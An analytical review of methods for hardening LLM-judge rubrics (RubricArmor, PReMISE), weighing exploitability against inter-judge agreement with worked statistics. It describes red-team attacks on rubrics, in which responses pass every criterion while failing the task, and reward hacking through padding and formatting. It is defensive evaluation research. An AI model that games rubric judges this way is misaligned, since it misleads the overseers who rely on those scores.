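PReMISE edits reusable criteria and chooses among the results. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead write a rubric for a single prompt. Their method, RubricArmor, repeatedly attacks and repairs the rubric before anyone uses it for training. A judge marks each criterion as passed or failed, and a response's score is the share of criteria it passes.

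In each round, an attacker writes a complete response meant to pass every criterion while failing the task, and describes the defect. The attack succeeds if the response passes every criterion and a separate model, which is given neither the criteria nor the scores, confirms that the defect is present and does substantial harm. In one example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks. *Rubricon* (2026) probes rubrics in a similar way, by having a model write the weakest plausible answer that passes every criterion.

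After a successful attack, another model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect. RubricArmor accepts the change if it passes two tests:

- The attack response now fails at least one criterion.
- A reviewing model confirms that the failure really comes from the defect, that the rubric still covers the task's other requirements, and that it doesn't exclude valid alternative answers.

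The reviewing model also checks that each criterion covers a single requirement, contains the facts needed to judge it, and doesn't overlap with the others. Because the rubric is for one prompt, those facts can include the answer, such as the shop's 30-day limit.

Yang and colleagues evaluated the rubrics by how often the better of two responses got the higher score, with half credit for ties. They averaged this accuracy over nine sets of response pairs. They also removed parts of the attack step to find out which ones mattered.

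| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the prompt, with no repair | 70.11% |
| Attacker only describes possible defects | 71.69% |
| Attacker writes a response, but doesn't try to make it bad | 72.80% |
| Full method | 77.09% |

The two partial versions gain 1.58 and 2.69 points over the direct rubric, and the full method gains 6.98, more than both together. This suggests that repair works best when the rubric is repaired against an actual bad response. However, both partial versions also skip having a separate model confirm the defect, so some of the difference may come from that check. On one set, which tests whether a judge notices subtle departures from instructions, describing defects without confirming them lowered accuracy from 74.67% to 69.08%. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs based on unconfirmed defects can penalise valid responses.

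The strongest earlier method Yang and colleagues tested reached 73.97%, about three points below RubricArmor. But all of these figures come from ordinary response pairs. The researchers don't report how often a new attacker succeeds against the finished rubrics, so they have no figure to compare with PReMISE's VFR.

### When the repairs level off

RubricArmor runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. It stopped early on more than half of the prompts. When Yang and colleagues varied the maximum from zero to eight rounds, accuracy rose quickly at first and then levelled off. They interpret the levelling off as a sign that the rubric is converging and fewer attacks succeed against it.

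A rubric can also stop changing because the attacker can't find the remaining defects. By default, one model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, wrote the initial rubric, attacked it, confirmed the defects, made the repairs and reviewed them. If that model can't identify a claim as false, it's unlikely to exploit the claim, and later steps are unlikely to catch it. PReMISE uses models from different developers as attacker, judge and verifier, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Attacking the finished rubrics with a different model would help show whether they still have defects that the first attacker missed.

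On one benchmark, the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement must have come from changing existing criteria. Individual criteria could have become longer, however, because RubricArmor has no word limit like PReMISE's.

### Results from training

Yang and colleagues also used the rubrics as rewards to train three small models on 2,000 user requests. They compared RubricArmor with the direct rubrics and three earlier methods on five measures of response quality. RubricArmor was best in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and measure.

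RubricArmor's lead over the next-best method varied. On one benchmark, the smallest model's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model rose from 15.62% before training to 24.34% with RubricArmor, compared with 22.84% for the next-best method. In another comparison, RubricArmor led by only 53.91% to 53.81%, which could easily be chance.

Both losses were to an earlier method, ChasingTail, which was slightly ahead for the same model on win rates that were not adjusted for length or formatting. RubricArmor led on the adjusted win rates. Yang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces gaming, since padding and heavy formatting are common ways to exploit a rubric. RubricArmor also had the highest average for all three models on a test of difficult medical conversations, scored with physician-written criteria that were not used in training. GPT-4.1 was the judge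 throughout, so these results still depend on an LLM judge, though not the one that supplied the rewards.

### What each method protects

Yang and colleagues don't report inter-rater agreement, so it is unclear whether RubricArmor's repairs reduce it, as PReMISE's do. They did test the finished rubrics with five other judge models, and accuracy improved with all five. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with objectively correct answers, it rose from 65.56% to 73.06% with GPT-4.1 and from 65.40% to 72.58% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The benefit therefore isn't specific to one judge, but judges with similar accuracy can still disagree. Leaving ties aside, two judges that are each right on 73% of pairs could agree on every pair, or on as few as 46% if they never made the same mistake.

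Under RubricArmor's acceptance rule, the reviewing model can reject a repair that drops a valid requirement or rules out a correct answer. The rule also requires criteria to be self-contained, which might help judges agree. But a repair that judges interpret differently can still pass, because only one judge scores the response. PReMISE's rule can reject such a repair based on measured agreement, at least when δ is small.

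PReMISE includes wrong rejections in its packet, but its acceptance rule doesn't check whether good responses still get high scores, and its condition on preference fit can miss a judge that has become stricter on all responses. RubricArmor has the reviewing model check for valid alternatives by reading the criteria, but it never has the judge score a set of good answers under the new wording.

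## What refinement gained, and why agreement fell

On all four datasets, refinement made PReMISE's criteria harder to exploit, but judges agreed less under the refined criteria. Agreement fell even for the constrained rubric, for which Roy and colleagues allowed no loss of reliability on development data.

| Dataset | α, first | α, constrained | α, unconstrained | VFR, first | VFR, constrained | VFR, unconstrained |
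|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Expert-5K | 0.304 | 0.286 | 0.233 | 48.0% | 36.8% | 26.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.634 | 0.622 | 0.610 | 44.2% | 36.4% | 31.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.719 | 0.709 | 0.672 | 54.0% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.469 | 0.458 | 0.438 | 39.4% | 32.9% | 28.2% |
| Mean | 0.531 | 0.519 | 0.488 | 46.4% | 36.0% | 29.9% |

Out of 500 attacks on an average criterion, 232 succeeded against the first rubric, 180 against the constrained one and 149 against the unconstrained one. Chance variation between attacks is far too small to explain these differences. The unconstrained version gained about 21 points on both Arena-Expert-5K and HH-RLHF, and agreement also fell most on those two datasets.

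The other measures changed less:

| Measure (mean of four datasets) | First | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate (lower is better) | 26.3% | 27.4% | 31.3% |
| Paraphrase ρ (higher is better) | 0.597 | 0.609 | 0.585 |
| Structural score, out of 5 | 4.21 | 4.39 | 4.45 |
| Preference accuracy | 65.0% | 64.9% | 64.8% |

The structural score rose with refinement on every dataset. Three models decide by majority vote whether a criterion passes each test of good form, and the score is the number of tests it passes. The tests are whether the criterion covers a single behaviour, contains no contradictory rules, can be judged from the prompt and response, is concrete enough to score, and has clear limits. For the last test, the models decide whether different judges would apply the criterion consistently. Two of the three models were also on the panel whose agreement fell,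 so a model's judgement that a criterion is well formed is a poor substitute for measuring agreement.

### What steady preference accuracy rules out

The VFR would also fall if the judge had merely become stricter with every response. Preference accuracy stayed almost constant, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation, because being equally strict with two responses doesn't change which one scores higher, and because preference accuracy depends little on the rubric.

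In the preference test, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall verdict. Its instructions are to weigh whichever criteria matter for the prompt. Auto-Rubric had the highest average accuracy in the study, 68.7%, even though hardly any of its criteria apply to a typical prompt. A judge can evidently ignore useless criteria and rely on its own preferences, so accuracy might have stayed near 65% even if refinement had ruined several criteria.

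Misleading criteria can make a judge less accurate. On UltraFeedback, DeepSeek-V3 was right 82.0% of the time without a rubric and 73.4% with PReMISE's first rubric. Average accuracy held steady after refinement, which suggests that refinement didn't push judges further from the preference labels. However, Roy and colleagues report only overall averages for the refined rubrics, so gains on some datasets could hide losses on others.

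Seeing many criteria together can also change how a judge applies each one. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares scoring all the criteria in one call with scoring each separately, using medical conversations. With Qwen3-32B, one of the three judges in the PReMISE preference test, the two methods agreed on 89% of individual verdicts, but they agreed on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. VFR and α are measured by judging one criterion at a time, so preference accuracy is a poor guide to how judges apply criteria in those measurements.

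A less prominent measure provides better evidence. DeepSeek-V3 scored both responses in each pair on every criterion, and Roy and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict the preferred response from the score differences. On pairs not used in the fitting, its accuracy was 66.5% with the first rubric, 67.0% with the constrained one and 66.4% with the unconstrained one. If the judge had started giving nearly every response a low score, the differences would have shrunk and accuracy would have moved toward 50%.

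That makes extremely harsh scoring unlikely but can't rule out a small, uniform drop in scores. The regression's accuracy on Arena-Expert-5K also fell, from 60.8% to 57.2%, with the unconstrained rubric. Only the share of good responses that still score at least 7 could show whether scoring became harsher.

### Whether the small loss of agreement is real

Roy and colleagues give no interval for the constrained rubric's loss of 0.012. A change of the same size in Han and Kim's HealthBench experiment, based on 799 items, had a 95% interval from −0.031 to 0.007, so it could easily have been chance. Han and Kim also had a model reword each original rubric without adding anything new. This changed α by −0.007 on the news summaries, +0.014 on HealthBench and −0.012 on the dialogues. Rewording alone can therefore change α by about 0.01.

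PReMISE's figure is an average over many more criteria, and agreement fell on all four datasets. With the constrained rubric, it fell by 0.018 on Arena-Expert-5K, 0.012 on HelpSteer3, 0.010 on HH-RLHF and 0.011 on UltraFeedback. If increases and decreases were equally likely, all four would be decreases one time in 16. The similar sizes of the decreases are stronger evidence of a real decline. Treating the four changes as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about −0.018 to −0.007 for the mean change, compared with −0.076 to −0.010 for the unconstrained rubric. However, four datasets are very few for this calculation, and they share the same judges and refinement procedure.

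Roy and colleagues also refined the rubric whose criteria they had chosen because they fit the preferences, and the results support the same conclusion.

| Rubric chosen for preference fit | α | VFR |
|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 0.499 | 43.2% |
| Constrained | 0.468 | 38.2% |
| Unconstrained | 0.474 | 33.7% |

Here the constrained version lost 0.031, more than twice as much as before. Two starting rubrics, two refined versions of each and four datasets give 16 comparisons, and α fell in every one. The comparisons reuse judges and baselines, so they aren't independent, but a fall this consistent is very probably not due to chance. The size of the constrained rubric's loss remains uncertain.

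For the original starting rubric, the loss of agreement is small in practical terms. The ratio of observed to chance disagreement rose from 0.469 to 0.481 with the constrained rubric and to 0.512 with the unconstrained one. If the spread of scores stayed the same, judges disagreed about 3% and 9% more, respectively.

### Clauses that judges interpret differently

To apply a clause against gaming, the judge usually has to decide whether some feature of an answer is genuine. In one of Roy and colleagues' worked examples, the original criterion is for appropriate and consistent language. The refined version gives no credit for switching to formal vocabulary when the meaning doesn't require it, or for repeating the prompt's jargon without showing understanding.

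Suppose the shop's chatbot writes casually and then mentions the customer's "statutory rights". One judge may think the legal term is necessary, while another sees it as padding. Under the criterion's original wording, both might have found the language acceptable. The refined criterion also limits the score to 1 if the response is in the wrong language, and judges will rarely disagree about that.

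Score limits can also magnify a small disagreement. Two judges might give an answer 7 and 8 for accuracy, differing only on whether one minor statement is false or imprecise. If the criterion now limits any answer with a false claim to 2, their scores become 2 and 8. Negative wording is another risk. Two of Han and Kim's judges passed a response that broke a rule against asking follow-up questions.

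Some of Huynh and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. They counted one essay as better than another only if it did at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Besides discussing the effect of complexity, they suggest that this strict rule lowers agreement because a dispute over any one criterion can change the result. A maximum-score cap has a similar weakness. Their evidence is indirect, however, because they measured agreement between judges and people and didn't compare different rules on the same scores.

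The other reliability measures in PReMISE partly support this explanation. DeepSeek-V3's flip rate rose on every dataset with both refined rubrics, by an average of 5 points with the unconstrained one. The new wording seems to leave even a single judge less certain, which wouldn't happen if each judge had its own firm interpretation. But paraphrase stability rose slightly with the constrained rubric, so its exact wording apparently mattered no more than before. Ambiguous clauses are a more convincing explanation for the unconstrained rubric, where both measures got worse.

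Even a clear clause can reduce agreement by making the judge's task harder. Judges can easily agree on which of two answers has more citations, but they may disagree on whether the citations support the claims, which a clause against empty citations requires them to assess. Some of the lost agreement may therefore have been about surface features, as with the pitch deck in Song and colleagues' study, and losing it would not be a defect.

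### Scores that bunch together

Less varied scores would also lower α. Applicability gates produce ties when a criterion is irrelevant to the prompt, and an anti-gaming clause can remove a difference that used to separate two responses. If observed disagreement stayed the same, a fall of only about 3% in chance disagreement would account for the constrained rubric's drop in α, and a fall of about 8% would account for the unconstrained rubric's.

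More ties don't always lower α, though, because a gate that every judge follows also removes any disagreement on those pairs. To simplify, suppose α uses squared differences and scores centre on 5. Then α is roughly the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between pairs, and the rest comes from differences between judges.

Suppose a criterion is relevant to half the pairs, and that on this half the variance is 4 between pairs and 4 between judges. On the irrelevant half, the judges mostly differ at random, with a variance of 0.5 between pairs and 1.5 between judges. Over all the pairs, α is (4 + 0.5)/(8 + 2) = 0.45. A gate that turns the irrelevant half into ties raises it to 4/8 = 0.50. But if the irrelevant half had a variance of 2 between pairs and 1 between judges, α would start at 6/11 = 0.55, and the gate would lower it to 0.50. In this simplified case, a gate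 lowers α only if judges agreed better on the pairs it turns into ties than on the rest.

Gates don't seem to have made criteria apply to many fewer prompts. On UltraFeedback, 57.7% of criteria were relevant to a typical prompt in both the first and the constrained rubric, and 55.2% in the unconstrained one. Gates could still have turned small differences on irrelevant prompts into ties, but Roy and colleagues don't report how often judges gave a 5, so this is untested.

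### Instructions that don't suit the comparison scale

Part of the drop in agreement could come from the agreement test itself, because gates that instruct the judge to give 0 and caps that limit a response's score don't fit the comparison scale. For example, if both responses contain a false claim and the criterion caps such responses at 2, one judge might give 2, while another might give 5 because the responses are equally flawed.

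A few such cases would be enough to explain the drop in agreement. In a rough calculation with squared differences and a score variance of 6, α falls by about 0.012 if one of the three judges answers 0 instead of 5 on 2% of pairs. The constrained procedure should reject many of the edits that cause these cases, because they would lower α on the development data too. The unconstrained procedure would keep them, which fits its larger loss. If this is the cause, the refined criteria might not reduce agreement at all when judges score single responses, as they do in the attacks.

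### Eighteen criteria or twenty

The unexplained drop from 20 criteria to 18 may also have lowered agreement. If the two missing criteria had unusually high agreement, removing them would lower the average even if judges applied the others exactly as before. A mean α of about 0.65 for those two would be enough to explain the constrained rubric's entire loss of agreement.

It can't explain the unconstrained rubric's loss. On HH-RLHF, the two missing criteria would need a mean α of 1.14, but the maximum is 1. It also can't explain the improvement in robustness. Even if every attack had succeeded against both missing criteria, removing them would lower the average VFR only from 46.4% to 40.4%, which is still well above 36.0%.

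The count of 18 may also be wrong. The structural score is the average number of tests that each criterion passes, so with 18 criteria it must be a whole number divided by 18. Seven of the eight scores that Roy and colleagues report for the refined rubrics are therefore impossible. For example, the constrained rubric scores 4.80 on Arena-Expert-5K, but the nearest possible scores are 4.78 (86/18) and 4.83 (87/18). With 20 criteria, all eight scores are possible, and 4.80 is exactly 96/20. The structural scores of all the other rubrics in the study fit their stated numbers of criteria.

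Roy and colleagues therefore probably scored the structure of 20 refined criteria. Either the figure of 18 is a mistake, or two criteria were dropped before the other measurements. The refined versions of the rubric chosen for preference fit kept all 20 criteria and their agreement still fell, so missing criteria are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in agreement.

### Data that would separate the explanations

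According to the refinement procedure, Roy and colleagues measured the VFR and α of seven single-operator versions of every criterion. With 20 criteria on each of four datasets, there were 560 edits. Averaging the changes for each operator would show which kinds of edit reduce agreement and whether they also lower the VFR. This would probably require no new experiments.

Other measurements would help to identify the cause:

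| Possible cause | What to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges interpret new clauses differently | The reasoning judges wrote on pairs where they newly disagree | They apply the new clause in different ways |
| The refined criterion asks a harder question | Human judgments of the same pairs | Some judges have moved closer to people |
| Scores have bunched together | Observed and chance disagreement separately | Chance disagreement falls, but observed disagreement doesn't rise |
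| Gates and caps don't suit the comparison scale | Agreement when judges score single responses | The loss shrinks or disappears |
| Criteria are missing | α for the remaining criteria in their original wording | It is already below 0.531 |

### Which operators should raise agreement

Rewriting abstract criteria in observable terms is the most promising edit, because it gives every judge the same features to look for. The closest edit tested is Han and Kim's clarification of contested clauses, which raised α on the news summaries.

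Decomposition should also help when a criterion combines several qualities that judges weigh differently, but the evidence is mixed. Huynh and colleagues compared overall essay scores with scores on separate criteria. For one essay task with a complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o matched people better on four of the five separate criteria than on the overall score. For two tasks with simpler rubrics, it usually matched people better on the overall score.

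The way the parts are presented matters too. When Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether responses followed instructions, its rank correlation with people was 0.464 when it judged each requirement in a separate call and 0.167 when it judged them all together. Han and Kim found that merely presenting the news-summary rubric as a list of sub-criteria lowered α by 0.021, with an interval from −0.038 to −0.005. PReMISE permits both making each part a separate criterion and numbering the parts within one criterion, but separate criteria therefore seem safer.

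An applicability gate should raise agreement if judges previously guessed on prompts where the criterion didn't apply, and if the gate's instruction fits the scale, which in a comparison means telling judges to call the responses equal. False-positive anchors resemble the examples that often helped in Huynh and colleagues' experiments, although PReMISE's ban on topic-specific examples may make the anchors vaguer. Do-not-reward clauses, maximum-score caps and non-compensation rules are more likely to lower agreement, because they depend on contested judgments or turn small disagreements into large ones. A do-not-reward clause that names an easily checked feature could be an exception.

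### Whether the trade-off is necessary

Gains in robustness did not come with proportionate losses of agreement. Constrained refinement reduced VFR most on HH-RLHF, by 15.9 points, and α fell least on that dataset. When Roy and colleagues refined the rubric chosen for preference fit, the unconstrained version beat the constrained one on both measures on two datasets. On HelpSteer3, the unconstrained version had an α of 0.559 and a VFR of 33.6%, compared with 0.525 and 38.9% for the constrained version. On UltraFeedback, it had an α of 0.438 and a VFR of 32.6%, compared with 0.416 and 41.2%. Both versions came from the same criteria and operators, so better edits than those in the constrained rubric were available on these two datasets.

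Still, α fell in all 16 comparisons, so this procedure seems to normally reduce agreement, as expected when the search ranks candidates by their predicted fall in VFR without regard to agreement. Some loss may be unavoidable when a clause makes judges assess substance instead of appearance. But much of it probably comes from particular edits, such as vague exclusions and score limits that don't suit the comparison scale. A search that ranked candidates on both measures and adapted its score limits to the scale could plausibly achieve a similar VFR with less loss of agreement, though nobody has tested this.

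## Choosing between the constrained and the unconstrained rubric

Anyone who refines a rubric has to decide how much agreement to give up for robustness. Roy and colleagues limit the loss with a reliability tolerance, δ. For each criterion, they search for the wording with the lowest VFR among those that lose no more than δ in reliability on the development split. The constrained rubric uses δ = 0, and the unconstrained one uses δ = ∞, which means no limit.

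Intermediate values of δ give a curve of possible results, and each combination of agreement and exploitability on the curve is an operating point. Raising δ only adds candidates, so the lowest VFR on the development split can fall or stay the same, but it can't rise. The curve moves in steps because each criterion has a limited number of rewrites. Suppose a criterion has three:

| Wording | Loss of α | VFR |
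|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 46% |
| Rewrite A | 0 | 40% |
| Rewrite B | 0.02 | 33% |
| Rewrite C | 0.08 | 31% |

A δ of 0 selects A, a δ of 0.02 selects B, and a δ of 0.08 or more selects C. An operator who tries only 0 and infinity misses B, which achieves 13 of C's 15 points of improvement with a quarter of the loss. Roy and colleagues describe sweeping δ to trace the whole curve but report only its two ends, so we can't tell how many of their criteria had a wording like B.

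They recommend the constrained rubric when the operator can't accept any loss of reliability, and the unconstrained one when robustness matters most, such as when the rubric is used to select responses and not just score them. This is sensible, but many operators could accept a small loss of reliability and would like to know how much robustness they would gain.

### What the last few points cost

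Roy and colleagues compare the gain in robustness with the loss of agreement. The constrained rubric lowered the VFR by 10.4 points and α by 0.012, a ratio they round to 8 points of VFR per 0.01 of α. The unconstrained rubric lowered the VFR by 16.5 points and α by 0.043, or 3.8 points per 0.01.

Both rates are averages measured from the first rubric. An operator choosing between the two refined rubrics needs the marginal rate for the step from one to the other. That step lowers the VFR by another 6.1 points and α by another 0.031, so the VFR falls by only about 2 points for each 0.01 of α lost.

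The difference can change the decision. Suppose an operator will accept a loss of 0.01 in α only if the VFR falls by at least 3 points. The constrained rubric suits this operator because it provides most of the improvement at a much better rate. The unconstrained rubric also meets the minimum on average, at 3.8 points, but its additional improvement over the constrained rubric falls short of 3 points per 0.01 of α. On these averages, the constrained rubric suits operators whose minimum is between about 2 and 8 points. The unconstrained rubric suits those with a lower minimum, and the first rubric suits those with a higher one.

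The table gives the points of VFR gained for each 0.01 of α lost.

| Dataset | First to constrained | First to unconstrained | Constrained to unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Expert-5K | 6.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 (10.2 points for 0.053) |
| HelpSteer3 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 (4.6 points for 0.012) |
| HH-RLHF | 15.9 | 4.5 | 1.4 (5.2 points for 0.037) |
| UltraFeedback | 5.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 (4.7 points for 0.020) |
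| Mean | 8.1 | 3.8 | 2.0 (6.1 points for 0.031) |

On every dataset, moving from the constrained to the unconstrained rubric gains less robustness per point of agreement lost than moving from the unrefined rubric to the constrained one. The difference is largest on HH-RLHF, where constrained refinement achieved three-quarters of the total robustness gain with about a fifth of the total agreement loss. On HelpSteer3, both steps reduced agreement by the same amount, and the second still added more than half as much robustness as the first. An operator with a minimum of 3 points would therefore choose the unconstrained rubric for HelpSteer3 and the constrained rubric for the other three datasets.

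These rates are rough. The rate of 8 is uncertain because its denominator, the constrained rubric's loss of α, is very small. If the true loss is from 0.007 to 0.018, the rate ranges from about 15 down to 6. The marginal rate has a larger denominator but still depends on the verifier. Correcting the VFR for the verifier's errors puts the marginal rate between about 1.7 and 2.4, depending on whether those errors were mostly on attacks or on ordinary responses.

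### A guarantee that didn't carry over to new data

Roy and colleagues call the constrained rubric "strictly Pareto-improved" over the first one, meaning that at least one thing got better and nothing got worse. That may be true of the development split, where the acceptance rule enforces it, but not of the audit, where agreement fell and the flip rate rose on every dataset. The abstract's description, "little change in inter-judge agreement", is more accurate.

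The guarantee failed more seriously for the rubric chosen for preference fit. To build that rubric, Roy and colleagues scored the preferred and rejected responses on each candidate criterion and kept only the criteria on which the preferred response usually did better. This removes criteria such as brevity, because the two responses often differ in length but the preferred one is shorter only about half the time. The table shows how refinement changed the rubric on each dataset.

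| Dataset | α, before | α, constrained | α, unconstrained | VFR, before | VFR, constrained | VFR, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Expert-5K | 0.267 | 0.262 | 0.238 | 38.5% | 34.6% | 30.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.575 | 0.525 | 0.559 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 33.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.683 | 0.669 | 0.659 | 49.8% | 37.9% | 37.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.471 | 0.416 | 0.438 | 42.4% | 41.2% | 32.6% |

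On UltraFeedback, the constrained rubric, which was meant to prevent any loss of reliability, lowered α by 0.055 and the VFR by only 1.2 points. The unconstrained rubric did better on both measures there and on HelpSteer3. On HH-RLHF, the two refined rubrics were about equally exploitable, so the unconstrained one lost 0.010 of α without a meaningful reduction in exploitability. The expected trade-off between reliability and exploitability appeared only on Arena-Expert-5K, at a marginal rate of 1.6.

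The results on HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback would be impossible if the measurements were exact and both settings chose from the same pool of rewrites. A rewrite with a higher α and a lower VFR than the constrained choice would also satisfy the constraint, so the search would have chosen it instead. Flip rate and paraphrase stability, which Roy and colleagues also count as reliability, are unlikely to explain why the constraint would exclude such a rewrite. The unconstrained rubric had fewer flips on both datasets (17.0% against 20.8%, and 31.8% against 34.9%) and practically the same paraphrase stability. More likely, measurements on the development split may have been misleading, or the two settings may have drawn on different rewrites, because a language model writes new text on each run.

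Weak evidence favours the first explanation. HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback are also the datasets where the selected criteria apply least often, to about 34% of prompts, compared with 47% on HH-RLHF and 58% on Arena-Expert-5K. When a criterion is irrelevant to most pairs, few pairs provide information about agreement, so α is harder to measure. With only four datasets, though, this pattern could be a coincidence.

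### How selection turns noise into a loss

Even with a modest measurement error, rewrites that lower a criterion's α can pass a rule against losses. Suppose that rewrites lower α by 0.03 on average, that their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.03, and that the development split measures each effect with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.06. If the effects and errors are normally distributed, about a third of the rewrites will show no loss and pass.

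The rewrites that pass will appear to raise α by 0.044 on average on the development split but will lower it by 0.015 on new data, because part of their measured advantage was luck. These numbers are only an illustration, since Roy and colleagues report neither the size of their development split nor its error, but the loss of 0.015 is similar to the 0.012 in their audit.

An operator can respond by requiring a safety margin, which amounts to a negative δ. In the example, requiring a measured gain of at least 0.05 halves the true loss to about 0.007. But only 12% of rewrites then pass, so more criteria keep their loopholes. Removing the loss entirely would take a margin of about 0.09, and only 3% of rewrites would pass.

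More data works better. Four times as many response pairs would halve the measurement error. About a quarter of the rewrites would still pass, and their average true loss would fall from 0.015 to less than 0.003. To save money, the operator can screen every rewrite on a small sample and use the extra pairs only for those that pass that screen.

The operator should also test the finished rubric on pairs that weren't used to choose it. This doesn't prevent a loss, but it gives an unbiased estimate of one. The analysis should count each response pair once, however many judges scored it. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges to compare two sets of responses in repeated samples of 100 pairs. On one category of items, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that treated each pair as one observation found one in 52%. An operator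 who counts votes could make the same mistake when comparing two rubrics.

The new pairs should come from the domain where the judge will be used, because *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) describes rubric edits that pass validation on a benchmark but still shift a judge's preferences in another domain.

### Sixteen candidates and a few attacks

An exchange rate can't settle the choice until the operator knows what a point of VFR is worth. Suppose a website collects 16 candidate answers to each question and publishes the one with the highest score. Each candidate has a 5% chance of being an attack like those in PReMISE. The chance that at least one of the 16 is a successful exploit is then

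1 − (1 − 0.05 × VFR)¹⁶

The result depends heavily on the share of attacks:

| Share of candidates that are attacks | First rubric | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| 5% | 31% | 25% | 21% |
| 20% | 79% | 70% | 63% |

At 5%, the constrained rubric prevents successful exploits on about 6 questions in every 100, and the unconstrained rubric prevents them on another 4. Correcting for the verifier's errors changes all three figures but leaves the gap between the refined rubrics at 3 to 4 points. The website wouldn't publish all of these exploits, because a successful exploit needs a score of only 7, and an honest candidate might score 9.

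Lower agreement also matters here, because a less reliable judge is worse at finding the best honest answer. To estimate the effect, we treat α as the share of the variance in a judge's scores that comes from quality, and assume normal distributions. The highest-scoring of 16 honest candidates is then, on average, 1.77 × √α standard deviations of quality better than a typical candidate. This advantage is 1.27 with the constrained rubric and 1.23 with the unconstrained one, so the unconstrained rubric loses about 0.04 standard deviations on every question.

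When 5% of candidates are attacks, the unconstrained rubric prevents an exploit on about 4% of questions and makes the average published answer 0.04 standard deviations worse. If the website would have published all those exploits, the two effects balance when an exploit is one standard deviation worse than the answer that would otherwise have won. An invented returns policy is presumably much worse than that, which favours the unconstrained rubric. The threshold rises to more than four standard deviations if only 1% of candidates are attacks, and falls to about half a standard deviation if 20% are. All these thresholds double if an exploit wins only half the time.

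The calculation is crude, because α in PReMISE comes from comparing two responses rather than scoring each one, and a website would probably add up scores on many criteria. But it shows that the share of attacks matters more than the exact exchange rate.

With ordinary models and no attacker, that share may be close to zero. Qin and colleagues tested this on 18 of the hard tasks in *ImpossibleRubrics*, whose questions press for conclusions the evidence can't support. Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each without seeing the rubric, and the judge picked the highest-scoring one. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the judge never picked a dishonest one. On the other five, every answer was dishonest, so no rubric could have helped. Overall, the winning answer was dishonest 27.8% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a random pick.

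The experiment used one rubric per task and one model to write the answers. Its 13 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 20%. Still, an operator in this position would gain more from a model that answers honestly than from a few points of VFR.

### Buying back agreement with another judge

The unconstrained rubric's lower agreement matters less if the operator can pay for more judging. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging three judges under the first rubric, which has an α of 0.531, gives a reliability of 0.77. Averaging four judges under the unconstrained rubric, which has an α of 0.488, gives 0.79. Adding a fourth judge therefore more than makes up for the lost agreement, but it requires a third more judge calls.

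This assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which is unlikely. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* included DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large 3, two of the three models in PReMISE's agreement test. On the main dataset, their α was 0.55, close to PReMISE's, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The paper converts this into a number of independent votes:

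effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. Going from three judges to four raises the figure only from 1.7 to 1.8.

*RoPoLL* (2026), a study of how to combine LLM judges' scores, has even lower ceilings for two of PReMISE's datasets. The average correlation between judges was 0.49 on HelpSteer3 and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, which gives ceilings of 2.0 and 1.4 effective judges. These ceilings are probably too low, since they seem to use correlations between the judges' scores, not their errors. Good judges' scores should correlate because they are scoring the same responses.

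A fourth judge can still make up for the lost agreement when judges share errors, because those errors also weaken the original panel of three. If shared errors account for a tenth of the variance in each judge's scores under both rubrics, quality accounts for 63% of the variance in the average score, both for three judges with the constrained rubric and for four with the unconstrained one. If shared errors account for a fifth, the figures are 48% and 47%, and the operator needs a fifth judge to do better than the original panel.

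The choice of extra judge also matters. Hossain and colleagues found that strong proprietary models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did (average correlations of 0.42 and 0.40). The correlation between a strong proprietary model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small open models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for just three of the strong models, so the small models' independence did not make up for their more frequent errors.

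### Why more judges may not stop exploits

Adding judges helps against exploits only if the judges are vulnerable to different ones. If 36% of attacks fooled each of three judges independently, about 30% would fool at least two. A majority vote with the constrained rubric would then be about as robust as one judge with the unconstrained rubric, and the operator would keep the constrained rubric's extra agreement. But if the same attacks fool all three judges, the vote fails on 36% of attacks, just as a single judge would.

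The evidence leans towards shared weaknesses, though it is thin. When Qin and colleagues swapped one Claude judge for another, no verdict on exploitation changed, but only ten of the 60 could have. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts cases where a model wrongly credited a response with meeting a criterion into three kinds:

- The response met only part of the criterion.
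- The response merely implied something that the criterion required it to state.
- The model checked the response at the wrong level of detail.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, though both models made the three kinds in nearly the same proportions. The paper interprets this as a sign of general limits on checking responses against rubrics. But two models can make the same kinds of mistakes on different responses, so the proportions alone don't show that an exploit that works on one model will work on the other. The sevenfold difference is more useful to an operator because it suggests that replacing a weak judge with a better one could reduce exploits more than adding a second weak judge.

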